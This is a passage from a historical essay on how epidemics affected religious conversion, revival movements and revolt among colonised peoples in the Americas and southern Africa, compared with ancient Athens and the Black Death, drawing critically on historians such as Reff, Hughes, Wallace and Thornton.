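At first, many people thought that baptism killed. The Jesuit chronicler Francisco Enrich explained that the Mapuche of southern Chile believed this because they had seen missionaries baptise only the dying. In 1672 a mother at a mission in the Chaco was so afraid of baptism that she hid her sick children under a blanket. In 1711 a Lule woman warned her community that a missionary was killing people by pouring poisoned water on their heads.

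Believing that baptism killed people was a reasonable mistake. If a priest baptises 100 people who each have an 80 percent chance of dying, about 80 of them will die soon after the ceremony, even though it does them no harm. Survivors who credited a native healer with their recovery made the same kind of mistake in reverse.

Recoveries gave other people the impression that baptism could heal. In Arauco, six wounded warriors recovered after baptism, while a woman who had refused it died. The Nebomes of Sinaloa began to call the priest as soon as they fell ill. Historians have often described a gradual change from fear of baptism to acceptance, but Ambrogio argues that the two existed side by side.

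Some parents apparently wanted the protection of baptism but feared the substances used in it. In a manuscript of the early 1620s, the Jesuit Andrés Pérez de Ribas described group baptisms in Sinaloa at which mothers stood in a circle with their babies. While the priest was busy on one side, some mothers on the other side slipped away to the river to wash off the salt, saliva and oil. Among the Yaquis in 1617, mothers wiped the salt out of their children's mouths because they thought the priests might be bewitching them.

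Ambrogio explains this through older ideas about healers. In many of these societies, people thought someone who could cure a sickness could also cause one. The Mapuche blamed illness on the *huecubu*, a harmful force or object that a sorcerer put into the body and a healer sucked out. Missionaries prayed for rain, treated the sick and talked about the afterlife, so people saw them as the same kind of healer. A person could then ask for baptism without thinking the old religion was false.

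People often turned to baptism only when other treatments had failed. Around 1750, a seriously ill woman at a mission among the Mocobí people of the Chaco asked a priest to baptise her, but he doubted that she was sincere. He later found her at a native healer's house, and she told him she had gone there because he had not cured her.

According to Ambrogio, requests for baptism rose dramatically during epidemics, and native healers also asked for it when they fell gravely ill. These requests support Reff better than the baptism totals do, because the sick and their families decided whether to ask. They are also evidence of how limited the interest could be, since adults in Chile and the Chaco tended to refuse baptism while they were healthy. In northwestern Mexico, however, many healthy people requested it.

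Some people accepted baptism for reasons that had little to do with disease. In 1636 a Mapuche prisoner facing execution agreed to be baptized so that the priest would bury him in a church instead of leaving his body to the dogs. In 1614 a Mayo man in northern Mexico quarrelled with people from a mission who had damaged his crops. The missionary settled the dispute by giving him a piece of iron, and the man brought sixteen relatives to ask for baptism because he wanted to live under such a good law.

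At San Javier in the Chaco, the Jesuits controlled the supply of yerba mate, a popular drink, and gave more to people who attended mass and worked. Cithaalin, a chief, had refused baptism, and his followers began to leave him for his baptised rival Aletin, who had more mate to share. Cithaalin's refusal therefore weakened his authority without the need for an epidemic.

Ambrogio Gali concludes from cases like these that religious motives only rarely led people to accept mission rule. This may separate religious and practical motives too sharply, since a mother who wanted a powerful rite to protect her child from sickness had both.

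### Nursing and new friends

Missionaries could also win converts by nursing the sick, since basic care prevents many smallpox deaths. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark argued that saving lives this way was central to Christianity's growth during the Roman epidemics of the second and third centuries.

Stark imagined a city of 10,000 people, 40 of them Christians. An epidemic kills 30 percent of the pagans but only 10 percent of the Christians, because the Christians nurse one another. This leaves 36 Christians and 6,972 pagans. The ratio goes from one Christian for every 249 pagans to one for every 194, so better survival by itself changes very little.

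Friendships matter more in his argument, because people usually join a new religion through someone they know. A pagan might have five close friends, one of whom is Christian. At the same death rates, an average of 2.8 of the four pagan friends survive, and the Christian friend has a 90 percent chance of surviving. The Christian share of the pagan's friends rises only from 20 to 24 percent. But if Christians who helped during the epidemic replace the friends who died, the share reaches 44 percent.

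The effect is even larger if Christians nurse their neighbours. Suppose each of the 40 Christians looks after five pagans, whose death rate also falls to 10 percent. Of these 200 patients, 180 survive, 40 more than would have without care. If half of the survivors become Christians, the city has 126 Christians after the epidemic, or one for every 55 pagans. Almost all of this growth comes from the assumption that half of the surviving patients convert, and no ancient source gives such a figure.

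*Plagues, Pagans, and Christians* tested Stark's hypothesis with a computer model and found support for it. A simulation can show that his mechanism would work under certain assumptions, but not that Romans behaved that way. Ehrman Blog's *superior health care as an explanation for the spread of christianity* calls the proposal controversial. One difficulty is that the best descriptions of Christian nursing come from bishops praising their own followers. Dionysius of Alexandria wrote in about 260 that many Christians caught the disease from their patients and died. If this happened often, the Christian death rate may not have been much lower than the pagan one.

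In Mexico, missionaries had an advantage over those Roman nurses because most of them were already immune to smallpox. They also gave advice. McCaa cites Motolinía's claim that measles killed fewer people in 1531 than smallpox had in 1520, partly because people had been warned, even in sermons, not to bathe while ill. But a few dozen Jesuits could personally nurse only a tiny share of the people in northern Mexico. Indigenous people also learned to care for the sick themselves, and Pomar, the historian of Texcoco, credited necessity and experience for their better survival in later smallpox outbreaks.

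The outbreak among the Hopi in 1898–99 suggests how much difference care could make. According to McCaa, who draws on a study by the historian Richard Frost, 24 of 421 people (6 percent) died where the sick received care, and 163 people (74 percent) died in a settlement half as large where they did not. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported similar totals at the time, with 184 deaths among 590 cases in two groups of villages with about 900 inhabitants.

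The gap between the two groups is larger than nursing alone would produce. The government agency also vaccinated people and imposed quarantines, and vaccination soon after exposure can prevent smallpox or make it milder. Some of those who accepted help probably had protection that no Roman Christian or Jesuit could offer. Doctors also had more trouble reaching the villages where most people refused help.

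The government's help also failed to win over its opponents. When the outbreak ended, officials bathed the villagers, gave them new clothes and fumigated their houses and corn. The Commissioner reported that a "hostile element" resisted this work. The Hopi were already divided over how far to cooperate with the government, especially on sending children to its schools, and the clean-up made the division worse. Stark's mechanism requires patients to become friends with their nurses, which is less likely when the nurses work for an authority the patients already distrust.

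### The Wendat, 1634–50

The Jesuits returned to the Wendat in 1634 after a few years' absence, and an epidemic began the same year. Others followed in 1636 and 1637, and smallpox in 1639. As in Chile, the missionaries at first baptised mainly the dying. Wendat observers saw priests put water on the sick, who then died, while the priests stayed well or recovered.

Accusations of sorcery became more serious with each outbreak. Taretande made his accusation at the council of January 1637. During the smallpox epidemic, some people beat missionaries and tore down crosses. Ambrogio notes that the Wendat also believed whoever had caused an illness could undo it. A family could therefore suspect a priest of sorcery and still ask for his help.

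The Wendat headmen let the Jesuits live and stay through the epidemics largely because of trade, whatever people thought of the priests' spiritual power. The Wendat depended on French goods, and the French had made it clear that accepting the missionaries was part of the alliance.

The Jesuits baptised about a thousand people during the smallpox epidemic of 1639–40, most of them in danger of death. Few of those who recovered practised Christianity afterwards. Large numbers of healthy adults joined the church only later in the 1640s, after the epidemics had ended. If the contrast between dying Wendat and healthy priests had been enough to convert people, as McNeill's argument implies, the Wendat should have converted in the years when accusations of sorcery peaked.

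From 1641 the Wendat had a new reason to convert, because the French sold guns to those who were baptised but not to others. The Iroquois, whose attacks on the Wendat were increasing, were getting guns from Dutch and English traders. In the Jesuits' report for 1642–43, their superior Barthélemy Vimont called the guns a powerful attraction and suggested that God meant to use them to make Christianity acceptable. He would have had no reason to invent a motive that made the converts look less sincere.

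Converts also got better treatment and prices at French trading posts. The historian Bruce Trigger pointed out in *The Jesuits and the Fur Trade* (1965) that about 15 percent of the Wendat were Christians in 1648, but half of the men in that year's trading fleet were converts or taking instruction. Christianity was therefore most common among those who had most to gain from French favour. Traders also spent more time with the French than others did, so some may have converted because they knew more about the religion.

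War then made the Wendat desperate for French help. The Iroquois destroyed several large Wendat towns in 1648 and 1649, and baptisms rose steeply as the danger grew. The survivors scattered, and many of those who fled with the Jesuits starved the following winter. Snipp lists smallpox among the Wendat and their neighbours in 1649–50, so the last wave of baptisms coincided with war, hunger and disease.

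The epidemics may still have contributed indirectly. They had killed about half of the Wendat, including many elders who knew the old rites and could have argued against the new ones. The smaller population also had more need of French guns and allies, and on this view, some Wendat became Christians because of that dependence. This explanation fits the timing better than a sudden loss of faith does, but the effects of disease would be very hard to separate from those of the war.

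### The church crisis of 1576

Most people in central Mexico had already accepted baptism when the cocoliztli epidemic of 1576 began. The historian Jennifer Scheper Hughes studied the aftermath in *The Church of the Dead* (2021) and reached almost the opposite conclusion to Reff's. *New book explores how plague shaped Christianity in the Americas* (Kish, 2021) quotes her as saying that Christianity spread "in spite of these diseases".

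The epidemic killed almost two million people, and the church lost much of its present and future membership. Sahagún wrote in November 1576 that people were dying of hunger without even a jug of water, and that charitable relief had run out. According to McCaa's summary, Sahagún feared that another three or four months of this would leave no natives at all. The missionaries had hoped to build an ideal Christian society in Mexico, but many now thought their church had no future there.

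At first, friars nursed the sick, and Hughes argues that this care became almost a sacrament for them. Muñoz Camargo, the historian of Tlaxcala, believed that remedies from Spaniards and clergy had saved many lives in 1576. But Mexico News Daily's *How 16th-century epidemics made Mexico’s Catholicism more indigenous* reports that the priests grew disheartened after several months and gave up much of the nursing. Hughes finds words suggesting abandonment in the *Codex Aubin*, whose Nahua writers had expected their pastors to look after them.

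After this withdrawal, Indigenous communities founded their own hospitals, organised care with some independence from the Spaniards, and took more control of their churches. In the sources that Hughes studied, people regarded themselves as thoroughly Catholic, sometimes as better Christians than the friars, though they often gave more weight to their own elders than to a difficult Spanish priest. The withdrawal should have hurt the church badly if nursing was what kept people in it, and these communities' continued Catholicism suggests otherwise.

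The archbishop of Mexico wanted to gather the surviving Indigenous people into fewer settlements and bring Spaniards into some of the emptied areas. Towns could resist this by insisting that their churches were theirs to run, because a parish church was a public institution that Spanish officials had to respect. Churches on Martha's Vineyard later helped Wampanoag communities survive in a similar way.

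In Hughes's account, the Spanish missionaries therefore lost the most authority. They had promised pastoral care but did not keep it up, and their parishioners kept the religion while relying less on them. Christianity lasted partly because it had become a way to hold a damaged community together under its own leaders.

Hughes's findings do not refute Reff's, because the two historians are partly answering different questions. Reff asks why people in the north first accepted missionaries, and Hughes asks why people who were already Christian stayed in the church after a catastrophe. Her evidence that missionaries despaired is strong, but it reveals little about what attracted converts. It does count against the idea that epidemics simply helped the church, because the church needed living members, and a disease could make people want baptism while killing most of those who received it.

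### Separating disease from other causes

To show that epidemics caused conversion, a historian would have to rule out several other influences that can produce the same pattern of baptisms:

| Influence | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deathbed baptism | More deaths automatically mean more baptisms | Wendat, 1639–40 |
| Peace and war | Missionaries relax or tighten their rules, or people need an ally | Southern Chile, 1612–55; Wendat, 1640s |
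| Forced resettlement | Crowded settlements bring people closer to both priests and infection | The archbishop's plan for central Mexico |
| Coercion | People accept a rite to avoid punishment | Central Mexico, where Spaniards banned public sacrifice |
| Trade and food | Converts receive goods that others cannot get | Guns among the Wendat; yerba mate at San Javier |

Ambrogio Gali argues that Jesuits on the fringes of the empire rarely used force because they had few soldiers nearby and it would have been counterproductive. But people could face other kinds of pressure, as Cithaalin did when his followers left. Where missionaries had soldiers behind them, some communities accepted baptism and later revolted, so even a large number of apparently willing converts could be misleading.

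Resettlement poses a harder problem because missionary work could itself spread disease. If priests gathered scattered families into one village, more people would probably accept baptism and more would also catch smallpox. The villages with the most disease would then have the most Christians, even if the deaths had persuaded nobody to convert. Lalemant admitted that the Wendat had died in the greatest numbers where the missionaries were most welcome, which could reflect this kind of contact.

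Reff offers a rough comparison of settled groups with mobile or isolated ones. The Seri, Navajo and Apache lived in small, mobile bands that had little contact with Spaniards or with settled peoples who could infect them. The Tarahumara and Varohío withdrew into remote canyons in Chihuahua. Reff thinks these ways of life helped them survive as distinct peoples, while many settled groups disappeared. But missionaries would also have had trouble reaching them, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of disease from those of missionary work.

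A better test would compare districts with similar missions, military conditions and trade, but different death rates. It would count only healthy adults who had asked for baptism, and check whether they were still practising Christianity some years later. The records would need to give each person's age and health as well as the date.

Garfias and Sellars used droughts to isolate the effect of population loss on royal rule, but their method would be hard to apply to conversions. A drought also drives hungry people to missions that have cattle and stored grain, so more baptisms in a dry district could result from hunger rather than disease.

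Reff, Hughes and Ambrogio Gali do not isolate the effect of disease in this way, since they work mainly from letters, chronicles and reports. Those sources are good evidence that sick people and frightened parents often wanted baptism, but much weaker evidence that the survivors would have remained outside the church without the epidemics.

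## When did epidemics provoke revolt or religious revival instead?

Some survivors who lost confidence in their priests or rulers followed native prophets instead of turning to the colonisers. These prophets blamed the suffering on people's neglect of their gods or adoption of foreign ways. A prophet who rivalled the existing chiefs and healers could cause a legitimacy crisis and still make people more willing to resist the colonisers.

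### Wallace's theory of revitalization

The anthropologist Anthony Wallace proposed a general theory of these movements in *Revitalization Movements* (1956). He defined a revitalization movement as a deliberate, organised effort by members of a society to construct a more satisfying culture. One of his main examples was Handsome Lake, a prophet of the Senecas, an Iroquois people in western New York. Wallace described five overlapping stages:

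1. **Steady state.** Customary ways of life meet most people's needs, and few people want radical change.
2. **Individual stress.** War, conquest, famine or disease makes those customs fail for more and more people. The Senecas had mostly fought for Britain in the American Revolution, and lost most of their land after it.
3. **Cultural distortion.** People give up on the accepted ways of coping and turn to harmful ones, such as heavy drinking or mob violence. Many Senecas drank heavily, including Handsome Lake, and they accused one another of witchcraft.
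4. **Revitalization.** A prophet, usually after a vision, works out a new code for living and preaches it. Disciples organise the followers and adapt the code to win over opponents. If enough people accept it, their way of life changes, and the movement settles into a church or party. Handsome Lake had his first vision during an illness in 1799. He preached against alcohol and witchcraft, and encouraged men to farm.
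5. **New steady state.** The new culture works well enough that most people stop looking for another. Some Iroquois still follow Handsome Lake's teachings today.

McNeill's account of demoralization ends at the third stage, when people no longer trust their own institutions and submit to the conquerors. Wallace also thought people could reach this point, but that it made them receptive to a prophet. Surrender would not end their distress, he thought, because they would still live in a culture that no longer met their needs.

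The theory is less useful for predicting whether a particular society will recover. In a later encyclopedia article, *Nativism And Revivalism*, Wallace accepted that extreme deprivation can produce apathy and dependence, as it did in concentration camps. He also wrote that movements often fail because someone suppresses them, their prophecies don't come true or too few people join. Their timing depends heavily on the prophet's personality and circumstances. Wallace derived his stages from societies that had produced a movement, so his evidence cannot show how many others suffered as badly and produced none.

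### Taki Onqoy in Peru

An epidemic, possibly smallpox, probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, before the Spaniards invaded Peru. More epidemics followed, including one in 1558–59. A few years later a priest named Luis de Olivera reported a new religious movement near Huamanga, now Ayacucho, in the southern highlands. It became known as Taki Onqoy, a Quechua phrase usually translated as "disease of the dance".

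The fullest description of Taki Onqoy comes from Cristóbal de Molina, a priest in Cuzco who wrote in about 1574 and relied on Olivera. *The Taki Onqoy and the Andean Nation* (Mumford 1998) summarises his account. The preachers taught that the huacas, the sacred places, objects and beings of the Andes, had come back to life after the Christians destroyed them. The Christian God had defeated the huacas when Francisco Pizarro's army arrived, but now they would defeat him. All the Spaniards would die, and the sea would rise and cover their cities.

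People could help by fasting and making sacrifices again. They had to stay out of churches, give up Christian names and refuse Spanish food and clothing. The huacas now entered people's bodies instead of speaking through stones and springs, and made them tremble and roll on the ground. The villagers then honoured the possessed with two or three days of dancing and drinking.

Molina also described the belief that the huacas would punish people who stayed Christian. The huacas were said to be hungry because nobody fed them any more, and baptism angered them most of all. They had grown worms to put into the hearts of the Spaniards, their livestock and the Andeans who kept the new faith. Those who returned to the huacas would have health and prosperity. This belief, like the angry god in the earlier Bayesian example, let people explain their misfortunes without giving up their old religion.

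It is much harder to tell how many people believed it. According to Mumford, everything historians knew about the movement came from three texts by two Cuzco priests, Molina and Cristóbal de Albornoz. Albornoz, a church inspector, claimed to have found 8,000 followers around Huamanga. His evidence consists mainly of testimonials he collected to support his requests for promotion. He gave witnesses detailed questions that contained his version of events, and most witnesses repeated the wording of the questions.

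Mumford reviews several historians who doubted Albornoz. Pedro Guibovich argued that the movement was much smaller than Albornoz claimed. Gabriela Ramos doubted that it existed as an organised movement at all, since Albornoz's first testimonial, from 1569, did not mention it. Juan Carlos Estenssoro suggested that rival clergy described ordinary Andean dances as madness to embarrass the Dominican friars who tolerated them.

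A source published later makes it less likely that the dance was entirely invented. Millones (2007), in *Mesianism in Hispanic America*, notes that a report by Bartolomé Álvarez describes a ritual with the same name and similar features in Oruro, in what is now Bolivia. This is evidence that the dance existed outside the Cuzco diocese, but not that it belonged to an organised sect with thousands of members, as Albornoz claimed.

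The link with epidemics is also uncertain. Marco Curatola, who discussed Taki Onqoy as a "crisis cult" in *Mito y milenarismo en los Andes*, suggested that its name referred to the diseases of the conquest and that it grew out of older rituals for keeping sickness away. But the historian Steve Stern estimated that epidemics killed only about 0.5 percent of the people around Huamanga each year, or about 14 percent over thirty years, far less than the worst epidemics in Mexico. If that is right, the movement began in a region that had coped fairly well with disease. Stern thought that people there felt guilty about having cooperated with the Spaniards.

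Taki Onqoy may also have divided Andeans. In a guide to finding huacas, Albornoz claimed that agents of the Incas still holding out at Vilcabamba had spread the new preaching and killed the keepers of local huacas. No surviving document from Vilcabamba mentions the movement, and Albornoz had reason to connect his work with the war against the Incas. His testimonials also describe some local lords as members. The movement's leaders wept and recanted in Cuzco after a sermon by Molina, and nobody reported an armed uprising.

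### The Tepehuan revolt of 1616

The Tepehuanes, who lived in and around the Sierra Madre in northern Mexico, rebelled against Spanish rule in November 1616. The revolt killed more than 200 Spaniards, ten missionaries and an unknown number of slaves and servants, according to *The Tepehuan Revolt of 1616* (Gradie 2000). One Spanish source estimated that 4,000 Tepehuanes died of causes related to the war.

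Smallpox struck the Tepehuanes in 1602 and 1607. Hartless (2017), in *Pacifying the Tepehuanes from 1590 to 1642*, reports that healers interpreted Halley's Comet in 1607 as a sign of disaster, and that smallpox broke out within a month. The outbreak made people more likely to believe the healers' claim that baptism and the Spaniards caused sickness and death. At El Zape, a healer blamed an epidemic on food that a priest had brought, and people refused both the food and baptism. One sick man eventually agreed to be baptised and felt better the next morning. The healer then asked to become a Christian as well.

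The prophet of the 1616 Tepehuan revolt mainly used disease as a threat, although popular accounts sometimes give the rebels the same complaint. According to the Jesuit Pérez de Ribas in *La rebelión de los tepehuanes*, the prophet, an old man with an idol, said that the gods had given Spain to the Spaniards, who had come to Mexico without permission. He told the Tepehuanes to kill the priests, the Spaniards and the long-standing Christians, or they would suffer sickness, pestilence and famine. He promised that anyone who died fighting would return to life within seven days, that old people would become young, and that storms would sink any ships bringing more Spaniards.

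Pérez de Ribas insisted that the Spaniards had done nothing to provoke the revolt and blamed it entirely on Satan. His account appears in his *History of the Triumphs of Our Holy Faith*, which he wrote partly to keep up support for the missions. A revolt by people who had watched their relatives die after baptism would have been awkward to explain to the missions' supporters.

Reff (1995), in *The "Predicament of Culture" and Spanish Missionary Accounts*, warns that missionaries' theology and literary models led them to see the devil's work in such revolts. In his view, the effects of disease and colonial rule set off the Tepehuan revolt and the Pueblo revolt of 1680, and both were millenarian movements, whose followers expected the existing world to end soon. Given this bias in the missionaries' accounts, the Jesuits' silence about disease is only weak evidence that it was not a cause. But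 the bias does not show that disease was the main cause, and the Tepehuan revolt came nine years after the smallpox of 1607.

Historians have proposed other causes. In Gradie's view, Tepehuan leaders wanted to regain control of their people and revive the wars with neighbouring groups that had given them their positions. Hartless argues that the missions threatened the Tepehuanes' whole social order, from marriage customs to the authority of shamans. Epidemics could have made both problems worse, because hunger and disease had led many Tepehuanes to move into the missions, where they came under the priests' control.

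The rebels also attacked Tepehuanes who opposed them. Hartless reports that Don Francisco, a headman whom the priests had sent to make peace, died of a flogging. The rebels were hard to defeat because they knew the mountains, and the Spaniards were still trying to control the region in 1642.

### Tenskwatawa and the witch-hunts of 1806

A healer's failure during an epidemic helped start one of the largest Native religious movements in the Ohio country. In early 1805, Lalawethika, a Shawnee healer who drank heavily and had a poor reputation, tried and failed to cure people in his village. That spring he collapsed, and his family thought he was dead. When he woke, he said he had visited the spirit world, and he soon took the name Tenskwatawa, "the open door". R. David Edmunds tells his story in the biography *The Shawnee Prophet* (1983).

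Tenskwatawa told people to give up alcohol, stop depending on European goods and share their property. He said the Master of Life, the creator, had made the British and French, but that the Americans were the children of an evil spirit. He also ordered his followers to throw away their medicine bundles, the sacred objects that healers and families used for protection. This explained why the old cures had failed and removed an important source of his rivals' authority.

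In 1806, some Delawares who suspected witchcraft after a serious epidemic invited Tenskwatawa to find the witches. He accused several people who were close to the Americans or to Moravian missionaries. The Delawares killed at least four of the accused, including Tetepachsit, an elderly chief who had signed away land, and Joshua, a Christian convert. Relatives of another accused chief eventually helped stop the killings.

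The movement gained followers from many peoples over the next few years, especially after a group of chiefs sold a large area of land in 1809. Tenskwatawa's brother Tecumseh turned the movement into a political and military alliance, and argued that no chief could sell land without the consent of all. But most Shawnees stayed with the chief Black Hoof, who wanted peace with the United States. The brothers increased the share of people willing to fight, but their quarrel with the established chiefs made it harder to act together.

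Disease also damaged Tenskwatawa's position. In the winter of 1808–09, it killed many Ottawas and Ojibwes at his town but few Shawnees, and some survivors suspected him of poisoning their relatives. Although the unequal mortality was between Native groups, people reacted much as the Wendat had to the Jesuits. Tenskwatawa lost most of his remaining authority in November 1811, when American troops survived an attack at Tippecanoe that he had said would succeed. Tecumseh continued to fight until his death in 1813.

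Most of the written evidence comes from American officials and missionaries who feared the movement, although they saw some of these events firsthand. The epidemic of 1805 was only one of the Shawnees' problems. They were also losing land and game, and alcohol was causing violence in their towns.

### Thornton's study of the Ghost Dances

The Ghost Dances of 1870 and 1890 allow a statistical test of the link between population loss and religious revival, because they spread among many peoples who had lost different shares of their population. Both began in western Nevada, and both promised that dancing would bring back the dead. *Nativist Movements (American Indian Revival Movements)* traces the first to Wodziwob, who introduced a mourning rite from his own community at Walker River. Wovoka, also of Walker River, started the second. The sociologist Russell Thornton argued that tribes joined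 because they were in danger of dying out, and called the dances deliberate efforts at "demographic revitalization".

Thornton (1982), in *Demographic Antecedents of Tribal Participation in the 1870 Ghost Dance Movement*, identified 103 peoples who knew of the 1870 dance, of whom 82 performed it at least once and 21 did not. Thornton compared participation with each people's size and with its population losses since the 1850s and since first contact with Europeans. Data on losses were missing for some groups.

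| Group | Number that danced | Share that danced |
|---|---|---|
| Lost half or more since the 1850s | 33 of 41 | 80% |
| Lost less than half since the 1850s | 12 of 23 | 52% |
| Lost 80 percent or more since contact | 30 of 41 | 73% |
| Lost less than 80 percent since contact | 23 of 31 | 74% |
| Had 200 members or fewer | 50 of 54 | 93% |
| Had more than 200 members | 32 of 49 | 65% |

Peoples with large recent losses were much more likely to dance. A difference this large would occur less than 2 percent of the time if recent loss and dancing were unrelated. The total loss since contact made no difference, but small groups were much more likely to dance than large ones. Thornton had found the same overall pattern for the 1890 dance. The results suggest that people were responding to a recent threat to their survival, which fits Wallace's theory better than it fits the demoralization account.

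Dancing was most strongly associated with recent losses among small groups, but the evidence is thin. Of the small groups that had lost at least half their members, 20 of 22 danced, compared with 2 of the 4 that had lost less. Among large groups, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The losses also had causes other than disease. In California in the 1850s and 1860s, settlers killed and enslaved many Native people and drove others from their sources of food. Thornton measured how many people a group had lost, not how they died, so the study cannot isolate the effect of epidemics. Many of the 1850s figures are Thornton's own estimates.

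The groups were also not independent of one another. Thornton counts seven groups from the Grand Ronde reservation in Oregon, for example, and lists six of them as participants. People on one reservation could easily have joined because their neighbours did, so counting the groups separately makes the sample look more informative than it is.

The anthropologist Henry Dobyns found similar problems when he reviewed Thornton's book *We Shall Live Again* in 1986. Thornton had counted some Pueblo towns separately but grouped others by language, and had used population figures from 1928 that Dobyns considered poorly researched. When Dobyns counted the Pueblos by town, the number of groups in the 1890 analysis rose from 73 to 91, and the clearest correlation became stronger. This recount could not improve the population figures, however.

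Wovoka taught that a disaster would destroy the whites and leave the land to faithful Native people and their returned ancestors. The dancers did not need to fight for this to happen and, according to Wallace, planned no violence. American officials nevertheless feared an uprising, and in December 1890 soldiers killed many Lakota at Wounded Knee, in South Dakota.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa of southern Africa destroyed much of their own food supply in 1856–57 after a cattle epidemic. Ships from Europe had brought the disease, lungsickness, to the Cape Colony in 1853, and it killed most of the cattle in the worst-affected herds. The Xhosa depended on cattle for milk and wealth, and used them in marriage payments and sacrifices to their ancestors. They had also just lost a long war against the British.

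In April 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse said she had met strangers near the mouth of the Gxarha River who told her that the dead would rise and bring healthy new cattle. The strangers said the Xhosa first had to destroy their grain, stop planting and kill their existing animals, which witchcraft had made impure. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message, and the most senior Xhosa chief, Sarhili, accepted it.

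Nongqawuse's order to kill their cattle seemed less absurd to people who expected to lose the animals anyway. An owner of ten cattle who thought lungsickness would kill seven was giving up perhaps three healthy ones. In exchange, she promised far more cattle and the return of dead relatives. Her order to stop planting was much more dangerous, because a household that obeyed would have no grain if she was wrong.

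*The Dead Will Arise* (Peires, 1989) estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. When the dead did not return on the predicted dates, many believers blamed the people who had kept their cattle. The dispute divided families and set some chiefs against their own followers.

Sir George Grey, the colony's governor, claimed that the chiefs had planned the famine to force their people into war. Peires rejected this. Starving people without cattle could hardly have supported a long campaign, and the chiefs had not prepared one. Colonial officials recorded Nongqawuse's statements after taking her prisoner, so even her own account is hard to trust. Grey then used the famine to send tens of thousands of Xhosa to work in the colony, and gave much of their land to settlers.

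The cattle-killing is an extreme exception to Wallace's expectation of renewal. People still believed in their ancestors and had not surrendered to the British, but by following a prophet with great discipline they lost the means to resist.

### Blame, leadership and colonial power

Revolt was more likely when people blamed the newcomers, but blame alone was not enough. The Wendat blamed the Jesuits but let them stay for the sake of French trade. Prophets usually blamed their own people as well, for accepting baptism, drinking or practising witchcraft. Followers could therefore respond at once, without an army, through acts such as fasting or dancing. This blame also gave them a reason to attack neighbours who refused to join.

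The response to an epidemic also depended on who was left to lead. Tenskwatawa was an unsuccessful healer and Nongqawuse was a girl with no office, so neither would normally have had much authority. People listened to such figures more readily when a crisis had discredited or killed established leaders. But they needed someone who could command others, like Tecumseh or Sarhili, to turn belief into large-scale action. On Martha's Vineyard, leading Wampanoag families had joined the church, so anyone who wanted to revive the old religion would have had to oppose them.

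Colonial power affected whether a revival could become a revolt. Missionaries lived among the Tepehuanes and interfered with their daily lives, but Spanish troops were few and the mountains were close. Around Huamanga, the Church could arrest the leaders of Taki Onqoy and send them to Cuzco. The Lakota lived on reservations within easy reach of the army, which attacked them even though they had not rebelled.

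Handsome Lake and Tenskwatawa preached in the same decade, and both condemned alcohol and witchcraft. The Senecas lived on small reservations surrounded by American settlers, and Handsome Lake told them to farm and stay out of war. Tenskwatawa's followers could still settle beyond the American frontier and get weapons from the British in Canada, and they went to war.

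## Does catastrophe usually break a society's trust and will to resist?

Tenskwatawa's followers and the Tepehuan rebels lived through epidemics and colonial expansion at the same time, so their reactions cannot show what a catastrophe does by itself. In most disasters where no newcomers arrived to conquer the survivors, people lost trust in particular leaders but went on obeying and fighting. Some of these disasters strengthened the people in charge.

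### The plague of Athens

Plague reached Athens in 430 BC, in the second year of its war with Sparta. The historian Thucydides, who caught the disease and recovered, described it in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. The city was overcrowded because its leading statesman, Pericles, had told country people to leave their farms to the invading Spartans and move inside the walls. People died in the streets and temples, and families threw their dead onto other people's funeral pyres.

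According to Thucydides, the plague began a general lawlessness. People spent their money quickly because they might die tomorrow. They no longer feared the gods, since the pious died as often as everyone else, or the law, since nobody expected to live to stand trial. They had prayed in the temples and consulted oracles, but gave up when neither helped.

To the Athenians, the gods even seemed to favour Sparta. Apollo's oracle had promised to help the Spartans, and the plague broke out just after they invaded and hardly touched their homeland. People in the port of Athens at first suspected the Spartans of poisoning the water tanks. Like the Wendat later, the Athenians could blame a hostile god or a human crime.

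The plague killed 1,050 men from one force of 4,000 heavy infantry in about forty days. It returned in the winter of 427–426, and Thucydides put the total deaths at 4,400 heavy infantry and 300 cavalry, plus an unknown number of other people. Modern estimates often put the loss at a quarter to a third of the population.

At first the Athenians lost heart. They asked Sparta for peace, and when that failed they turned on Pericles and fined him, but soon afterwards they elected him general again. The city was therefore still punishing and electing its leaders when, by Thucydides's account, nobody feared the courts. He may have been describing only the worst weeks, or exaggerating the contrast with Pericles's speech in praise of Athens, which he placed just before the plague.

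Athens fought on for 26 years after the plague began, until 404. In 415 it still had the men and the confidence to send a large fleet to conquer Syracuse, in Sicily. Opponents of the democracy briefly overthrew it in 411, but that was after the Athenians had lost the whole expedition.

This may be partly because Athenians could punish a leader without rejecting the system that had put him in office. In Beetham's terms, they withdrew consent from Pericles but kept the rules for giving it to somebody else. Their religion also adapted, and in 420 they took up the cult of the healing god Asclepius from Epidaurus, a city on Sparta's side.

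### The Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351, a loss similar to McCaa's estimate for Mexico in 1520. The dead included Alfonso XI of Castile, who died in 1350 while besieging Gibraltar and was succeeded by his son. In England, the plague killed two successive choices for archbishop of Canterbury between May and August 1349.

Most governments nevertheless survived. Edward III of England had to put off a parliament in 1349, but that June his council ordered labourers to work for their old wages. Over the following years, royal officials prosecuted thousands of people who had asked for more. England and France also resumed their war, and an English army captured the French king at Poitiers in 1356.

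The clergy were in a more difficult position, because they explained the plague as God's punishment and offered prayer as the remedy. Many priests died visiting the sick, and others refused to go. In January 1349 the bishop of Bath and Wells told the dying to confess to a layman, or even to a woman, if they could not find a priest. Groups of flagellants, who whipped themselves in public to appease God, went from town to town in Germany and the Low Countries, and some defied the local clergy. The pope condemned the flagellants in October 1349, and their movement soon collapsed.

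People who thought their priests had failed had no other religion to join whose followers were clearly healthier. The English chronicler Henry Knighton told a story about a foreign king who saw his people dying and set out for the pope's court at Avignon to become a Christian. After twenty days on the road, the king heard that Christians were dying too, and went home. In another of Knighton's stories, the Scots took the plague for God's judgment on the English and gathered an army to invade, but the disease then killed about 5,000 of them. The first story is probably a legend, and Knighton's enjoyment of the second makes him an unreliable source for it. But both illustrate how quickly an apparent sign of divine favour could disappear once the disease spread to everyone.

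Many Christians blamed Jews instead, and mobs murdered entire communities over a rumour that they had poisoned wells. Pope Clement VI objected that Jews were dying of plague too. The violence did not threaten the Church or most rulers.

The best-known English revolt came in 1381, a generation after the plague. Its causes included new taxes and the wage laws, so the plague contributed indirectly. The rebels killed the archbishop of Canterbury and the royal treasurer but claimed to be loyal to the king.

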